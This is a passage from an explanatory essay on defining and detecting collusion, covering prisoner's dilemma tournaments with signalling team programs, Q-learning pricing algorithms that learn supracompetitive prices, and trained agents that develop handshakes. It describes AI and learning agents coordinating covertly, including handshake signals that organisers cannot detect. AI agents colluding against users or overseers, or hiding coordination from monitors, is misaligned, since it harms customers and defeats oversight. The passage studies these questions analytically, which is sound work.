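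Some researchers keep the elements that Foxabbott and colleagues removed. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination between agents that departs from the system designer's intended rules and benefits the agents at the expense of others. Southampton did not collude by that standard, since it announced its method publicly and Kendall said that the rules did not exclude it. The definition also covers tacit coordination that emerges without direct communication, but it is hard to see how agents could keep secret something they never arranged. *Colosseum* (2026) studies teams that are supposed to pursue a common goal, and measures collusion by how far a coalition's behaviour falls short of the best result for the whole team.

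In everyday speech, whether people call something collusion may depend less on secrecy than on whether they disapprove of it. The LessWrong post *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that many people described OpenAI's agents as colluding on their message board. Hardly anyone would use the word for friends who secretly plan a surprise birthday party, unless the guest of honour hated it.

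### Simplified Collusion

Slany and Kienreich wanted a definition precise enough for a proof about what computers can and cannot decide, so they defined Simplified Collusion. It applies to two programs that do not randomise and that each produce at least i + j moves, where i and j are whole numbers. The pair is colluding if, after the first i moves, the first program plays D and the second plays C on each of the next j moves.

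Always-defect and always-cooperate meet this definition for any i and j. The organisers put both into the 2005 single-entry league as standard programs, so by this definition they had entered a colluding pair. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge the problem but argue that calling the pair collusive would not be completely wrong, because someone could enter one always-defect program with many always-cooperate programs to support it. Many good programs never defect first, so they would earn only 3 points a round from the supporters, while always-defect would earn 5.

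The definition requires one side to defect, so it misses any group whose members cooperate with one another. It can also miss the paper's own group. In the previous section's example match, the Godfather defects in rounds 4 to 8 while the Hitman cooperates. The pair counts as colluding with i = 3 and j = 5, but not with j = 6, because the Godfather cooperates in round 9 to begin another handshake.

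Even with the longest interval between handshakes, 26 rounds, the Godfather defects at most 25 times in a row, twice to encode the length and 23 times afterwards. So if j is 26 or more, Godfather and Hitman never count as colluding, however long the match and whatever the value of i.

Strictly speaking, the definition does not apply to this pair. The Godfather chooses its coded moves at random, and the definition covers only programs that do not randomise. More importantly, the programs in the definition do not play each other. Each writes its own list of moves without access to the other's, whereas a strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma responds to the moves played so far. We could easily repair both faults by fixing the random choices in advance and writing two programs that each simulate the whole match, one listing the Godfather's moves and the other the Hitman's. But the result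 would still only be a test for a run of one-sided defection.

Slany and Kienreich call the definition "simplistic" and concede that deciding what is really collusion "cannot be solved by formal methods alone".

### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six pairs. The first is two entrants who independently submitted tit-for-tat. The second is two entrants who agreed to form a peaceful group, whose members cooperate with one another and play well against outsiders. The third is always-defect with always-cooperate, and the fourth is Godfather with Hitman. The last two are pairs of firms that charge a supracompetitive price. The firms in the fifth pair use learning algorithms they developed independently, and those in the sixth use software from the same vendor.

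Comparing the definitions requires a few assumptions. For the tournament programs, an agreement means one between entrants, payoffs are points, the harmful action is defection, and the baseline is joint defection. For the firms, the harmful action is charging the high price, buyers count as players, and the baseline is the competitive price. "Depends" means that the description of the case does not give enough information to decide.

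| Definition | Two tit-for-tats | Peaceful group | Always-defect, always-cooperate | Godfather, Hitman | Two learning algorithms | Same vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement or concerted practice** | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Depends |
| **Reward-punishment scheme** | Yes | Depends | No | No | Depends | Depends |
| **Outcome above the one-period level** | Yes | Yes | For one player | For one player | Yes | Yes |
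| **Colluders gain, a victim loses** | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Communication and harmful actions** | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Secret breach of the designer's rules** | No | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Depends |
| **Simplified Collusion** | No | No | Yes | Depends | No | No |

No pair gets the same answer from every definition. No definition clearly classifies the Godfather and the Hitman as colluding, even though one team designed them to collude. The agreement test is uncertain because an agreement needs at least two parties, and the same team wrote both programs. Similarly, a company does not conspire with itself when its head office sets the prices in two of its branches. But an organiser who treats every program as a separate player might call the common plan an agreement.

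The pair also doesn't meet Harrington's definition, which describes firms that would cheat if they could get away with it. A Hitman would score more by defecting, since it gets nothing in most rounds when it cooperates and would get at least 1 point in each if it defected. But it cooperates because Slany and Kienreich wrote it that way, so no reward or threat is needed to stop it from defecting.

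The two independent tit-for-tat entries fit Harrington's scheme, because each rewards cooperation and answers a defection with a defection. It would be strange to accuse them of anything, though, because nobody in the match loses points, whereas the same behaviour in a market would take money from customers. Definitions that require a victim handle this case better, but they also exclude every other tournament pair in the table.

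Under the reward-punishment definition, the two learning algorithms are colluding if they have learned to retaliate against price cuts, but not if their prices have only drifted upwards, as in Cho and Williams's model.

When firms share a vendor, whether the law treats it as collusion depends largely on what everyone knew. Two shops might buy the same software because it is cheap and never discuss it, but Hartline and colleagues report that, by current US standards, a third party may not coordinate sellers on an algorithm known to produce supracompetitive prices. Dorner calls collusion through a central supplier of this kind "hub-and-spoke". In 2021 he thought it might already justify legislation, but that it was too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms.

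### Why no definition does both jobs

Suppose the members of the peaceful group also play tit-for-tat. Then the pairs in the first two columns have identical code and identical transcripts, and only evidence about the entrants can tell them apart. A definition based only on the programs and their moves must therefore count both pairs as colluding or neither, even though only one pair made a deal. A definition that separates them has to include the agreement, so nobody can apply it from the match alone.

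One argument for leaving purpose out of the definition is that customers are harmed equally either way. When both shops post 15, the ten customers lose a total of 20 a day, whether or not the shopkeepers met beforehand. A definition based on conduct also covers learning algorithms, which may reach a harmful result that nobody intended. And firms can use it to work out in advance what they must avoid, provided that it relies on information they have.

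Hartline and colleagues try to meet that last requirement by defining non-collusion. They use a measure called calibrated regret to test whether a seller's prices make sense for some plausible cost. They also require that a seller be able to comply whatever its rivals do, and that a seller who makes the best use of its information not count as colluding. For example, hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and should be free to raise their prices on the same days.

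That example also shows why courts have been reluctant to judge firms by their prices. Independent sellers react to the same news, so a definition based on parallel prices will catch some who have done nothing wrong. A shopkeeper can avoid an agreement by declining to discuss prices with the shop across the road, but cannot avoid noticing what that shop charges. Defining collusion by agreement also lets the organisers of a game set their own rules. Kendall could allow groups in 2004, and a different organiser could ban them, without either having to decide which sequences of moves are suspicious.

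This approach leaves some harmful conduct legal. The Supreme Court defined tacit collusion as a way for firms to share monopoly power, but described it as "not in itself unlawful" in a passage that Hartline and colleagues quote. Breyer accepted this on the grounds that a court cannot order a firm to ignore its rivals. That reason is weaker when a program sets the prices. As Hartline and colleagues note, Harrington has pointed out that an algorithm can be inspected in a way that a human manager cannot, and has discussed prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties. Although a court could not easily order a shopkeeper to stop thinking about retaliation, it could order a firm to remove retaliation from its software if it had a way to find it there.

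## Why does mutual cooperation not show an agreement?

Before treating 400 identical moves as evidence of an agreement, an organiser has to rule out that each program was simply acting in its own interest. That is difficult because cooperating serves a program's own interest under quite ordinary conditions.

### When self-interest is enough

Suppose both players use grim trigger, and after every round there is a probability δ that the match continues. Economists call δ the discount factor. In a market, it usually measures how much a firm values the next period's profit compared with this period's. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of

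R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once. The other player then defects for the rest of the match, so the best the defector can get in each later round is P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that value the match lasts two rounds on average, and cooperating and defecting are both worth 6 points. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. For the two shops, the threshold is (30 − 25)/(30 − 15), or one third, so neither shop will undercut the other if it values tomorrow's profit at a third of today's or more.

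Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, so players must be more patient to sustain cooperation. A player can defect against it once, accept 0 in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds the player gets 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3δ, which is a gain unless δ is at least two thirds.

The calculation assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both players know that a match will end after 200 rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 200. Each should therefore expect the other to defect then, whatever happens in round 199, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 199 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Yet the six "nice" programs in Axelrod's tournament cooperated with one another to the end, which perfectly selfish players would not have done.

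### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can support many other patterns of play. According to the folk theorem, as Bichler and colleagues summarise it, players who are patient enough can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, including outcomes that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting, so two patient players can sustain almost any pattern that gives both of them more than 1 on average. For example, one player might defect in every fourth round while the other always cooperates. The first would average 3.5 points and the second 2.25, and each could keep the other to the pattern by threatening to defect forever.

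The theorem doesn't predict which pattern the players will choose, and permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so an agreement could help them choose. Two strangers are unlikely to arrive independently at a rule that lets one of them defect every fourth round, so that pattern would be some evidence of contact. But they could settle on cooperating in every round without an agreement, because it is the most obvious way to do well together.

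All the pairs below cooperate in every round if nothing goes wrong. The middle column shows what happens if one program defects once by accident.

| Pair | After one accidental defection | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| **Two always-cooperates, entered by strangers** | Cooperation continues | No |
| **Two tit-for-tats, entered by strangers** | They take turns defecting | No |
| **Two grim triggers, entered by strangers** | Both defect for good | No |
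| **Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, entered by strangers** | At most one defection in reply | No |
| **Two learning programs that settled on cooperation** | Depends on what they learned | No |
| **Two tit-for-tats, entered by partners** | They take turns defecting | Yes |
| **Two grim triggers, entered by partners** | Both defect for good | Yes |

Even in a three-round match, 16 possible programs cooperate throughout against a cooperative opponent. They can fill the two places in 16 × 16 = 256 ways, all with the same transcript. An accidental defection would help the organiser identify the strategies, but not which players had an agreement. Partners may have chosen grim trigger to punish anyone who broke their pact, and strangers may have chosen it to protect themselves, but the programs would react in the same way.

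### Programs that learned to charge high prices

Competition authorities face a similar difficulty when learning algorithms set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether such algorithms would learn to collude without instructions or communication. Much of the later research repeats or disputes their experiment.

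They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and a price. Each entry estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

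The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest result gets. At first the program chooses prices at random, which researchers call exploration. Over time it explores less and charges the price with the highest estimate more often.

In the basic experiment, two firms sold similar but not identical products and chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program could see both prices from the previous period, which made 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. With 15 prices to choose from in each situation, it had 3,375 table entries to learn. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each group of settings, and treated learning as complete once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

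They measured the results with a ratio that later papers call the Collusion Index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. In the earlier example from Cho and Williams, where competing firms earned 32 each and a cartel 36, a profit of 35 would give an index of 0.75. Calvano and colleagues found average values between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. In their main experiment, which used a discount factor of 0.95, the average was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Small values mean little, because the competitive price was not one of the 15 options, and rounding it up was enough to produce an index of about 0.12.

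Some researchers put prices into the formula instead of profits, which gives lower numbers for the same behaviour. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment and reported a price index of 0.67. In this market, two firms charging that average price would have a profit index of about 0.86, almost exactly what Calvano and colleagues found. Profits change little as prices approach the monopoly level, so firms can earn most of the monopoly profit at a noticeably lower price.

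Harrington's definition of collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme, so high profits alone would not have satisfied it. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested cases where punishment could not work. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, charged close to the competitive price. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also competed. At a discount factor of 0.35, the index was only 0.16. This roughly fits the theory, since grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price in their market only if the discount factor is above about 0.4.

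Their best-known evidence is a forced-deviation test. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers made one of them cut its price for a single period, then let both return to their learned strategies. The other program cut its price in response, and then both prices gradually rose, usually reaching their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut briefly raised the profit of the program that made it but reduced that program's total profit in more than 95 per cent of cases. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut.

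The programs never learned grim trigger. With that strategy, exploration would sooner or later have made one of them defect by accident, trapping both in a long price war. The strategies they learned let them recover, and about half the sessions ended with each program playing a best response to the other, at least in the situations that arose.

### Punishment or a return to habit?

The programs' response in the forced-deviation test looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness. But according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Epivent and Lambin found that the programs responded in much the same way when one of them raised its price. A price increase sends customers to the competitor, so the competitor seems to have no reason to punish it. When Epivent and Lambin let the programs choose only prices below the competitive level, the programs even started price wars when one of them raised its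 price towards that level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed both reactions in 1,024 trained pairs. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices eventually returned to their old pattern in 1,006. After a forced increase to the monopoly price, the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average.

This does not by itself rule out a punishment scheme. Two firms could settle on a price and treat any departure from it as a violation. Epivent and Lambin accept that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium, but they know of no human cartel that has worked that way.

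The prices' return to their old level has a simpler explanation. Once learning has stopped, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually reach a pair that has occurred before and then repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same resting price or cycle. Prices therefore returned there after any cut, increase or other disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found this too, in 92 per cent of their sessions, but interpreted it as an ability to resume cooperation.

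As a control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned to their previous prices in 70 per cent of trials and took 14 steps on average, compared with 99 per cent and 5 steps for the trained pairs. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but a return alone is weak evidence of a scheme.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both programs first lowered their prices even further. The researchers considered this hard to explain as a mechanical return to a resting point but natural as punishment. However, a table of 225 entries, unlike a spring, need not return prices steadily to their resting point. It can lower them further before raising them again, without having any rule about violations.

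A better test of deterrence is whether a seller could profit by departing from the high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single price cut, followed by a return to the old strategy, usually lowers the seller's profits, as it did in 92 per cent of their pairs. But they calculated that a seller who knew the rival's whole strategy, and chose every later price with the rival's reactions in mind, could earn 17.5 per cent more on average than the trained programs did. Both programs were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

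This seems to contradict the original finding that about half the sessions ended in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the results differ mainly because the two papers define a deviation differently. By their reading, Calvano and colleagues checked whether a program could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned strategy, a test that leaves out longer plans. Differences in training might also matter, but when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the possible gain was still 10.4 per cent.

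The new calculation sets a very high standard, because real sellers don't have a copy of their competitor's strategy. Two firms could leave the 17.5 per cent unclaimed for years. That would explain high prices without showing that a threat kept them high, as Harrington's definition requires.

Two further results suggest that the programs had not learned a general rule for dealing with competitors. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a grim trigger opponent that began at a high price, 77 per cent undercut it within four periods and started a permanent price war. With a discount factor of 0.95, they could have earned more by cooperating. When programs trained in different pairs played each other without further learning, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The high prices seem to depend on two particular programs having learned together, so inspecting one of them alone might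 reveal nothing.

But the evidence for genuine punishment schemes does not come only from Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market. In some runs, the programs learned collusive prices with strategies that were best responses to each other, and did so much faster than the original programs. Speed matters in practice because a seller who changes prices once an hour would need 114 years to complete a million periods. These results show that algorithms can learn to collude in Harrington's sense, but someone who sees only the high prices cannot tell whether they have.

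### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues accept that some learning algorithms reach high prices by mistake. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* (2023), they distinguish genuine collusion, which depends on learned strategies, from spurious collusion, in which sellers keep prices high because they have failed to discover that cutting them would be profitable. They were responding to work by the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes.

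Asker and colleagues studied short-sighted programs that updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged. Such a program may try a low price during a bad period, form a poor estimate of it and rarely try it again. When the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned and updated all the estimates, prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues reply that those programs explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Bichler and colleagues cite research in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they explored enough.

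Programs can also raise their prices together without remembering anything about each other, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Suppose each of the two shops' programs keeps only one estimate of daily profit for each price. Both shops are charging a price of 13 and making a profit of 15 a day, so their estimates for 13 drift down towards 15. Their estimates for a price of 15 stay where they were when the programs last charged it, say at 20. Each program switches to the higher price once its estimate for 13 falls below 20. If both switch on the same day, each shop earns 25, so both estimates for the higher price rise and the programs keep charging it. The high prices last until one program happens to try 13, earns 30 and begins another period of low prices.

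Neither program can retaliate, because neither remembers what the other did. But this process depends on timing. If one shop switches to 15 while the other still posts 13, the shop that switched earns nothing that day, its estimate for 15 falls, and it soon returns to the lower price.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested how much the timing matters. In its simulations, two programs updated their prices at random times, and whenever one updated, the other did so at the same moment with probability q. At q = 1 the programs always updated together, as in most earlier research, and at q = 0 they never did. For programs without memory, the profit index was high when q was high and the programs explored little, but it fell to about the competitive level at q = 0. In another run, two programs updated together 100,000 times and then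 had to update separately. After the switch, they stopped returning to high prices and eventually charged low ones most of the time.

Programs given the competitor's current price were much less sensitive to timing. Their index remained high even when they never updated together. When programs were given only the competitor's average price since their own last update, high profits largely disappeared at low values of q.

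Conjeaud and colleagues also tested for punishment by forcing price cuts and checking whether a computer could distinguish the reactions of trained programs from those of untrained ones. The computer consistently could when the programs had access to current prices. But this shows only that training produces a recognisable reaction to price cuts. The researchers did not force price increases, so they may have detected the same indiscriminate return to old prices that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

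The timing results can still help an investigator choose between explanations. Spontaneous coupling is plausible in a repeated auction, where everyone bids at once. It is less plausible for online shops that change prices whenever their stock runs low, so high prices there are more likely to have another cause. Coupling is also plausible among petrol stations in Western Australia, where the law has required simultaneous daily price changes since 2001. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most researchers find evidence of higher prices and tacit collusion under this rule. But the rule also makes it easier for human managers to follow one another, so the higher prices do not show that algorithms became coupled.

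### Sellers who misread demand

In Cho and Williams's model, firms charge cartel prices because they mistake accidental parallel price movements for responses to their own decisions. If both firms assumed that the other's price did not depend on theirs, the high-price episodes would not recur. But when firms can choose between that assumption and the mistaken belief that their rival is responding to them, the data they generate lead them to favour the mistaken belief.

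A seller can make a similar error without thinking about competitors at all. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers who estimate demand from their own prices and sales alone, whom they call oblivious. Suppose a seller's sales are actually

2.5 − p + 0.4r,

plus some random variation, where p is its own price and r is its competitor's. The seller has no costs. Raising p by 1 costs it one unit of sales if the competitor's price stays the same. But if the competitor's price usually happens to rise at the same time, some customers have less reason to leave, and the seller concludes that they care less about its price than they really do.

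Let k be the average amount by which the competitor's price moves when the seller's own price rises by 1. The seller will then estimate that it loses only 1 − 0.4k units. If both sellers make the same error, they will settle at a price of

2.5 / (2 − 0.4(1 + k)).

When k is 0, the price is 1.56, the competitive level. When k is 1, it is 2.08, the price a cartel would choose. Values of k in between give intermediate prices, such as 1.79 when k is 0.5.

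Oblivious sellers could correct the error by making enough random price changes of their own, because these are unrelated to the competitor's. But if they experiment less and less over time, k depends partly on early chance events. Wu and Zeevi show that the same algorithms in the same market can then settle at many different average prices. In simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price and some came close to the cartel price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices stayed near the competitive level.

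The seller that experiments more learns its true demand and can respond well to its competitor, while the other keeps losing money. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment at least as much as its competitor. If they all keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices move around the competitive level, but the experiments cost money. Sellers do better by including competitors' prices in their estimates of demand. In Wu and Zeevi's model, each seller prefers to do this whatever the others do, and when all do it, prices become competitive.

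Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring competitors is not a reliable way to collude. The high prices depend on sellers experimenting at similar rates, which Wu and Zeevi consider unlikely without explicit coordination. An investigator might therefore ask how two sellers came to have the same settings. But the settings could also match because both sellers bought the same software and never changed the defaults.

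It is unclear how closely these simulations resemble real pricing software. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning, the basis of most of the experiments. The results also depend heavily on the number of available prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 without adding training, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

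Bichler and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 28 per cent in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software. Margins did not change at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition. German stations do not have to change their prices at the same time, so spontaneous coupling is a less likely explanation. But the higher margins could come from programs that punish price cuts, programs that estimate demand incorrectly, or an agreement between the owners.

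## Why does one-sided defection not show an agreement?

One-sided defection looks more suspicious than mutual cooperation because the player that keeps cooperating scores nothing, when it could get at least 1 point a round by defecting too. A sensible program would stop cooperating after a few rounds. If a program keeps cooperating to the end, an obvious explanation is that somebody wrote it to help its opponent, as Slany and Kienreich wrote the Hitman to help the Godfather.

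But the pair as a whole also loses, because it gets 5 points a round instead of the 6 it would get from mutual cooperation. As with the Southampton team, the sacrifice makes sense only if first place matters more than the combined score. Au and Nau point out that their independent program did much better than the teams in the 2005 noisy league if each leader's score is averaged with its helpers' scores.

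The organiser therefore has to consider the prize before interpreting the moves. If the prize goes to the team with the best average, a program that lets itself be exploited is probably just a bad program. If it goes to the best individual score, the program may be a helper or may still just be bad.

The two shops lose even more from this pattern. If one always posts 15 and the other always posts 13, together they earn 30 a day instead of 50, and all of it goes to the cheaper shop. The shopkeeper posting 15 would presumably want something in return for agreeing to this, so an investigator could look for a payment.

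### The single-entry league of 2005

The 2005 league reserved for single entries had 50 programs, including the organisers' own standard strategies. APavlov, entered by Jia-wei Li, came first, 1.2 per cent ahead of OmegaTitForTat. Slany and Kienreich examined the results closely because the margin was small. It was plausible that other programs had secretly helped APavlov, since Li had entered a group in the noisy league that year.

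Three entries at the bottom of the table scored 16,934, 16,383 and 16,228. These scores were lower than those of two standard programs, one that moved at random (18,153) and NEG, which plays the opposite of its opponent's previous move (17,176). Slany and Kienreich thought that scoring so low must have taken "quite an amount of ingenuity". They suspected that somebody had planted the three programs to lose, and they published the opening moves of two of them, ALT and TCO3.

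| Opponent | Moves of the suspected helper | Moves of the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **APavlov** | C D D C C D D C C C C C C | C C D D C C D D D D D D D |
| **OmegaTitForTat** | C D D C C D D C C D D C C | C C D D C C D D C C D D D |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C D D C C D D C C D D C | C C D D C C D D C C D D |

ALT and TCO3 made the same moves against APavlov and OmegaTitForTat. From round 8, they kept cooperating while APavlov defected. They didn't seem to give tit-for-tat this advantage, though only TCO3's moves against tit-for-tat are printed. Slany and Kienreich therefore inferred that APavlov's opening moves contained a signal.

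ALT and TCO3 also submitted to OmegaTitForTat, which counted against this theory because Slany and Kienreich knew they had not arranged it. They concluded that both leading programs had triggered the submission by accident, much as an outsider might take over a Hitman. They attributed this to the routines that both programs use to correct for occasional mistakes.

The published code for OmegaTitForTat suggests a slightly different cause. The program normally plays tit-for-tat but keeps two counters, one of which tracks how many times in a row the opponent has changed its move. When that counter reaches three, the program cooperates twice to break a possible cycle of retaliation. ALT and TCO3 never change their move twice in a row in these matches, so this correction never happens.

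The other counter measures how random the opponent looks. It rises by 1 when the opponent's latest move differs from the opponent's previous one, and by another 1 when it differs from OmegaTitForTat's previous move. It falls by 1 when the opponent cooperates twice in a row. Against ALT or TCO3, the counter is 0 in round 3, 3 in round 7, 6 in round 11 and 8 in round 13. At 8, OmegaTitForTat treats the opponent as random and defects. The opponent then cooperates in every round, which keeps the counter at 8, so OmegaTitForTat continues to defect.

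APavlov stopped cooperating with these opponents for a similar reason. A version in the Axelrod library, based on Li's published work, plays tit-for-tat for six rounds and then assigns the opponent to one of five classes. ALT and TCO3 both open with C D D C C D, which doesn't fit any of the recognised patterns, so this version classes them as random and defects from round 7. Its moves match all 13 of APavlov's published moves.

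That explains the defections but not why ALT and TCO3 kept cooperating in response. The simplest explanation is that they followed the same rule as NEG. In all three matches, every move they made after the first was the opposite of the opponent's previous move. A program with this rule defects after its opponent cooperates and cooperates after its opponent defects. It will therefore keep cooperating with any opponent that defects every round, without needing a signal. Tit-for-tat never defects that steadily against such a program, because the two fall into a four-round cycle in which each defects twice.

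Slany and Kienreich write that the suspects did not submit to standard strategies, but tit-for-tat is the only example they give. The match against always-defect would be a better test, because the suspects should have cooperated throughout it if they followed NEG's rule.

This explanation also makes the suspects look like poor helpers for APavlov. If the suspects kept to the rule for 200 rounds, tit-for-tat would score 450 points against each of them, the library's version of APavlov 476, and OmegaTitForTat 967. APavlov reclassifies its opponents every six rounds. By round 19 the suspect has cooperated six times in a row, so APavlov classes it as cooperative and returns to tit-for-tat. If Li's original program did the same, each suspect gave OmegaTitForTat, the runner-up, about twice as many points as it gave APavlov, the winner.

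Slany and Kienreich conclude that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when exploitable programs respond to simple triggers. Their example supports a weaker claim, since their transcripts point to a plausible innocent explanation. But the transcripts cannot rule out a plan, because somebody might have chosen NEG's rule to reward programs that defect persistently.

### How often would programs match a signal by chance?

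Even when a program does respond to a particular sequence of moves, an opponent may play that sequence by accident. Suppose that one program in every match submits if its opponent opens with a particular sequence of six moves. An opponent that chooses each move by flipping a coin will play that sequence with a probability of 1/2⁶, or one in 64. A league of 50 entries has

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

pairs, so we would expect about 19 accidental matches. If both programs in each pair were waiting for a sequence, at least one would find it in about 38 pairs. With 15 moves, the length of Southampton's code words in 2005, the expected number of matches falls from 19 to 0.04.

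An accidental match can be much more or much less likely with real strategies than with coin flips. Most good programs cooperate until their opponent defects, so a sequence of six Cs would occur in a large share of matches and would hardly work as a signal. Few programs would open with six defections unless they always defect.

Moves also depend on the opponent's moves. A program that starts by cooperating and then follows NEG's rule will always open with C D D C C D against an opponent that begins like tit-for-tat, as APavlov, OmegaTitForTat and tit-for-tat itself do. A coin-flipping program has a one in 64 chance of opening that way, so an organiser who found the sequence in all three matches might wrongly think that three unlikely things had happened.

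The organiser should therefore judge how surprising a match is by comparing it with matches between ordinary strategies. Those strategies need to be a realistic mix that includes some bad ones, because the unusual sequences in 2005 came from the bottom of the table.

### Recognition that develops in training

A program may also have a real handshake that nobody designed. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, studied how 164 strategies spread through small populations. In their simulation, every program plays all the others. The computer then copies one program and removes another at random; high scorers are more likely to be copied. It repeats both steps until only one strategy is left.

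The researchers trained three programs specifically to take over such populations. During training, half of each population was copies of a candidate program and the other half was copies of one of 150 other strategies. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the candidates and kept the versions that took over most often. Training took fewer than 50 generations.

Two of the three programs developed handshakes. TF1 opens by cooperating twice and then defecting once, and afterwards cooperates with opponents that did the same. Against a copy of itself, TF2 cooperates once and defects twice before settling into cooperation. Both defect against almost every other opponent, as did the ordinary members of the Southampton team.

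The handshakes help a strategy survive because its copies get the benefits of cooperation while outsiders get very little. When Knight and colleagues added one program of another kind to a population of 13 copies of TF1, the copies won 99.7 per cent of the time on average. Copies of grim trigger, which has no handshake, won 95.9 per cent of the time.

Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the goal of the training, since similar programs trained to get high scores did not develop them. But the goal can't be the whole explanation, because they trained the third program, TF3, for the same goal with a simpler design and a little noise, and it has no handshake. A designer might therefore not know in advance whether training would produce a handshake. If she entered several copies of TF1 in a tournament, she could truthfully say that she had never written a code word.

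TF1 and TF2 use their handshakes to establish mutual cooperation, but training can also produce one-sided defection. Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs to play in a tournament with five standard strategies. The highest scorer received all the players' points, and the two learning programs shared those points if either of them won. The two programs could communicate only through their moves. Goodman gave them a handicap of 3 points per opponent, because otherwise they could have won just by defecting in the last round.

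The winning pairs all learned much the same routine. In round 1, one program defects and the other cooperates. In round 2, the program that has just defected cooperates. From then on it defects, while its partner cooperates and lets it win. The partner still defects against outsiders often enough to keep them from winning. Goodman calls the two roles master and servant. The routine is close to the one Slany and Kienreich designed by hand, but shorter.

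Goodman repeated the training 20 times and found winning combinations in 85 per cent of the runs. He also paired programs from different successful runs, and 58 per cent of those pairings could win the tournament without further training. Unlike the separately trained pricing programs, which mostly lost their high prices when paired, many of these programs could cooperate with programs they had not trained with. Goodman's explanation is that both programs in a pair had trained against the same standard strategies, and some signals lost fewer points than others against those opponents, so reversing the signals would have lowered their scores.

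This makes a shared signal weaker evidence that the designers were in contact, because two people who separately trained their programs against the same well-known strategies might end up with matching signals. But Goodman chose a shared prize to make the programs collude, so an investigator would find better evidence of collusion in the reward than in the opening moves.

It is also unclear whether this would happen in a full tournament. Goodman's detailed results come from matches of only six rounds, and during training the two programs learned values for 92 and 96 per cent of the possible situations. A 200-round match has far too many possible situations for the programs to learn values for such a large share of them.

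### Removing the suspected helpers

An organiser who cannot tell where a program's behaviour came from can still measure how much it helped another entrant, for example by removing the suspected helpers and recalculating the ranking. In the earlier example with 200 entrants, an emperor with 20 peaceful helpers earned 640 points and a good outsider earned 600. Without the helpers, both would have 3 × 180 = 540 points, so the emperor's whole lead came from them.

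The test would probably favour APavlov in the single-entry league. On the assumptions above, removing ALT and TCO3 would lower APavlov's score by about 950 points and OmegaTitForTat's by about 1,930, so APavlov would win by more.

But the test can only show that a program's rank depended on certain opponents, which is true of every program to some extent. Always-defect does well in any field with many always-cooperate programs, no matter who entered them. For this reason, *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions* recommends evaluating strategies over many different fields.

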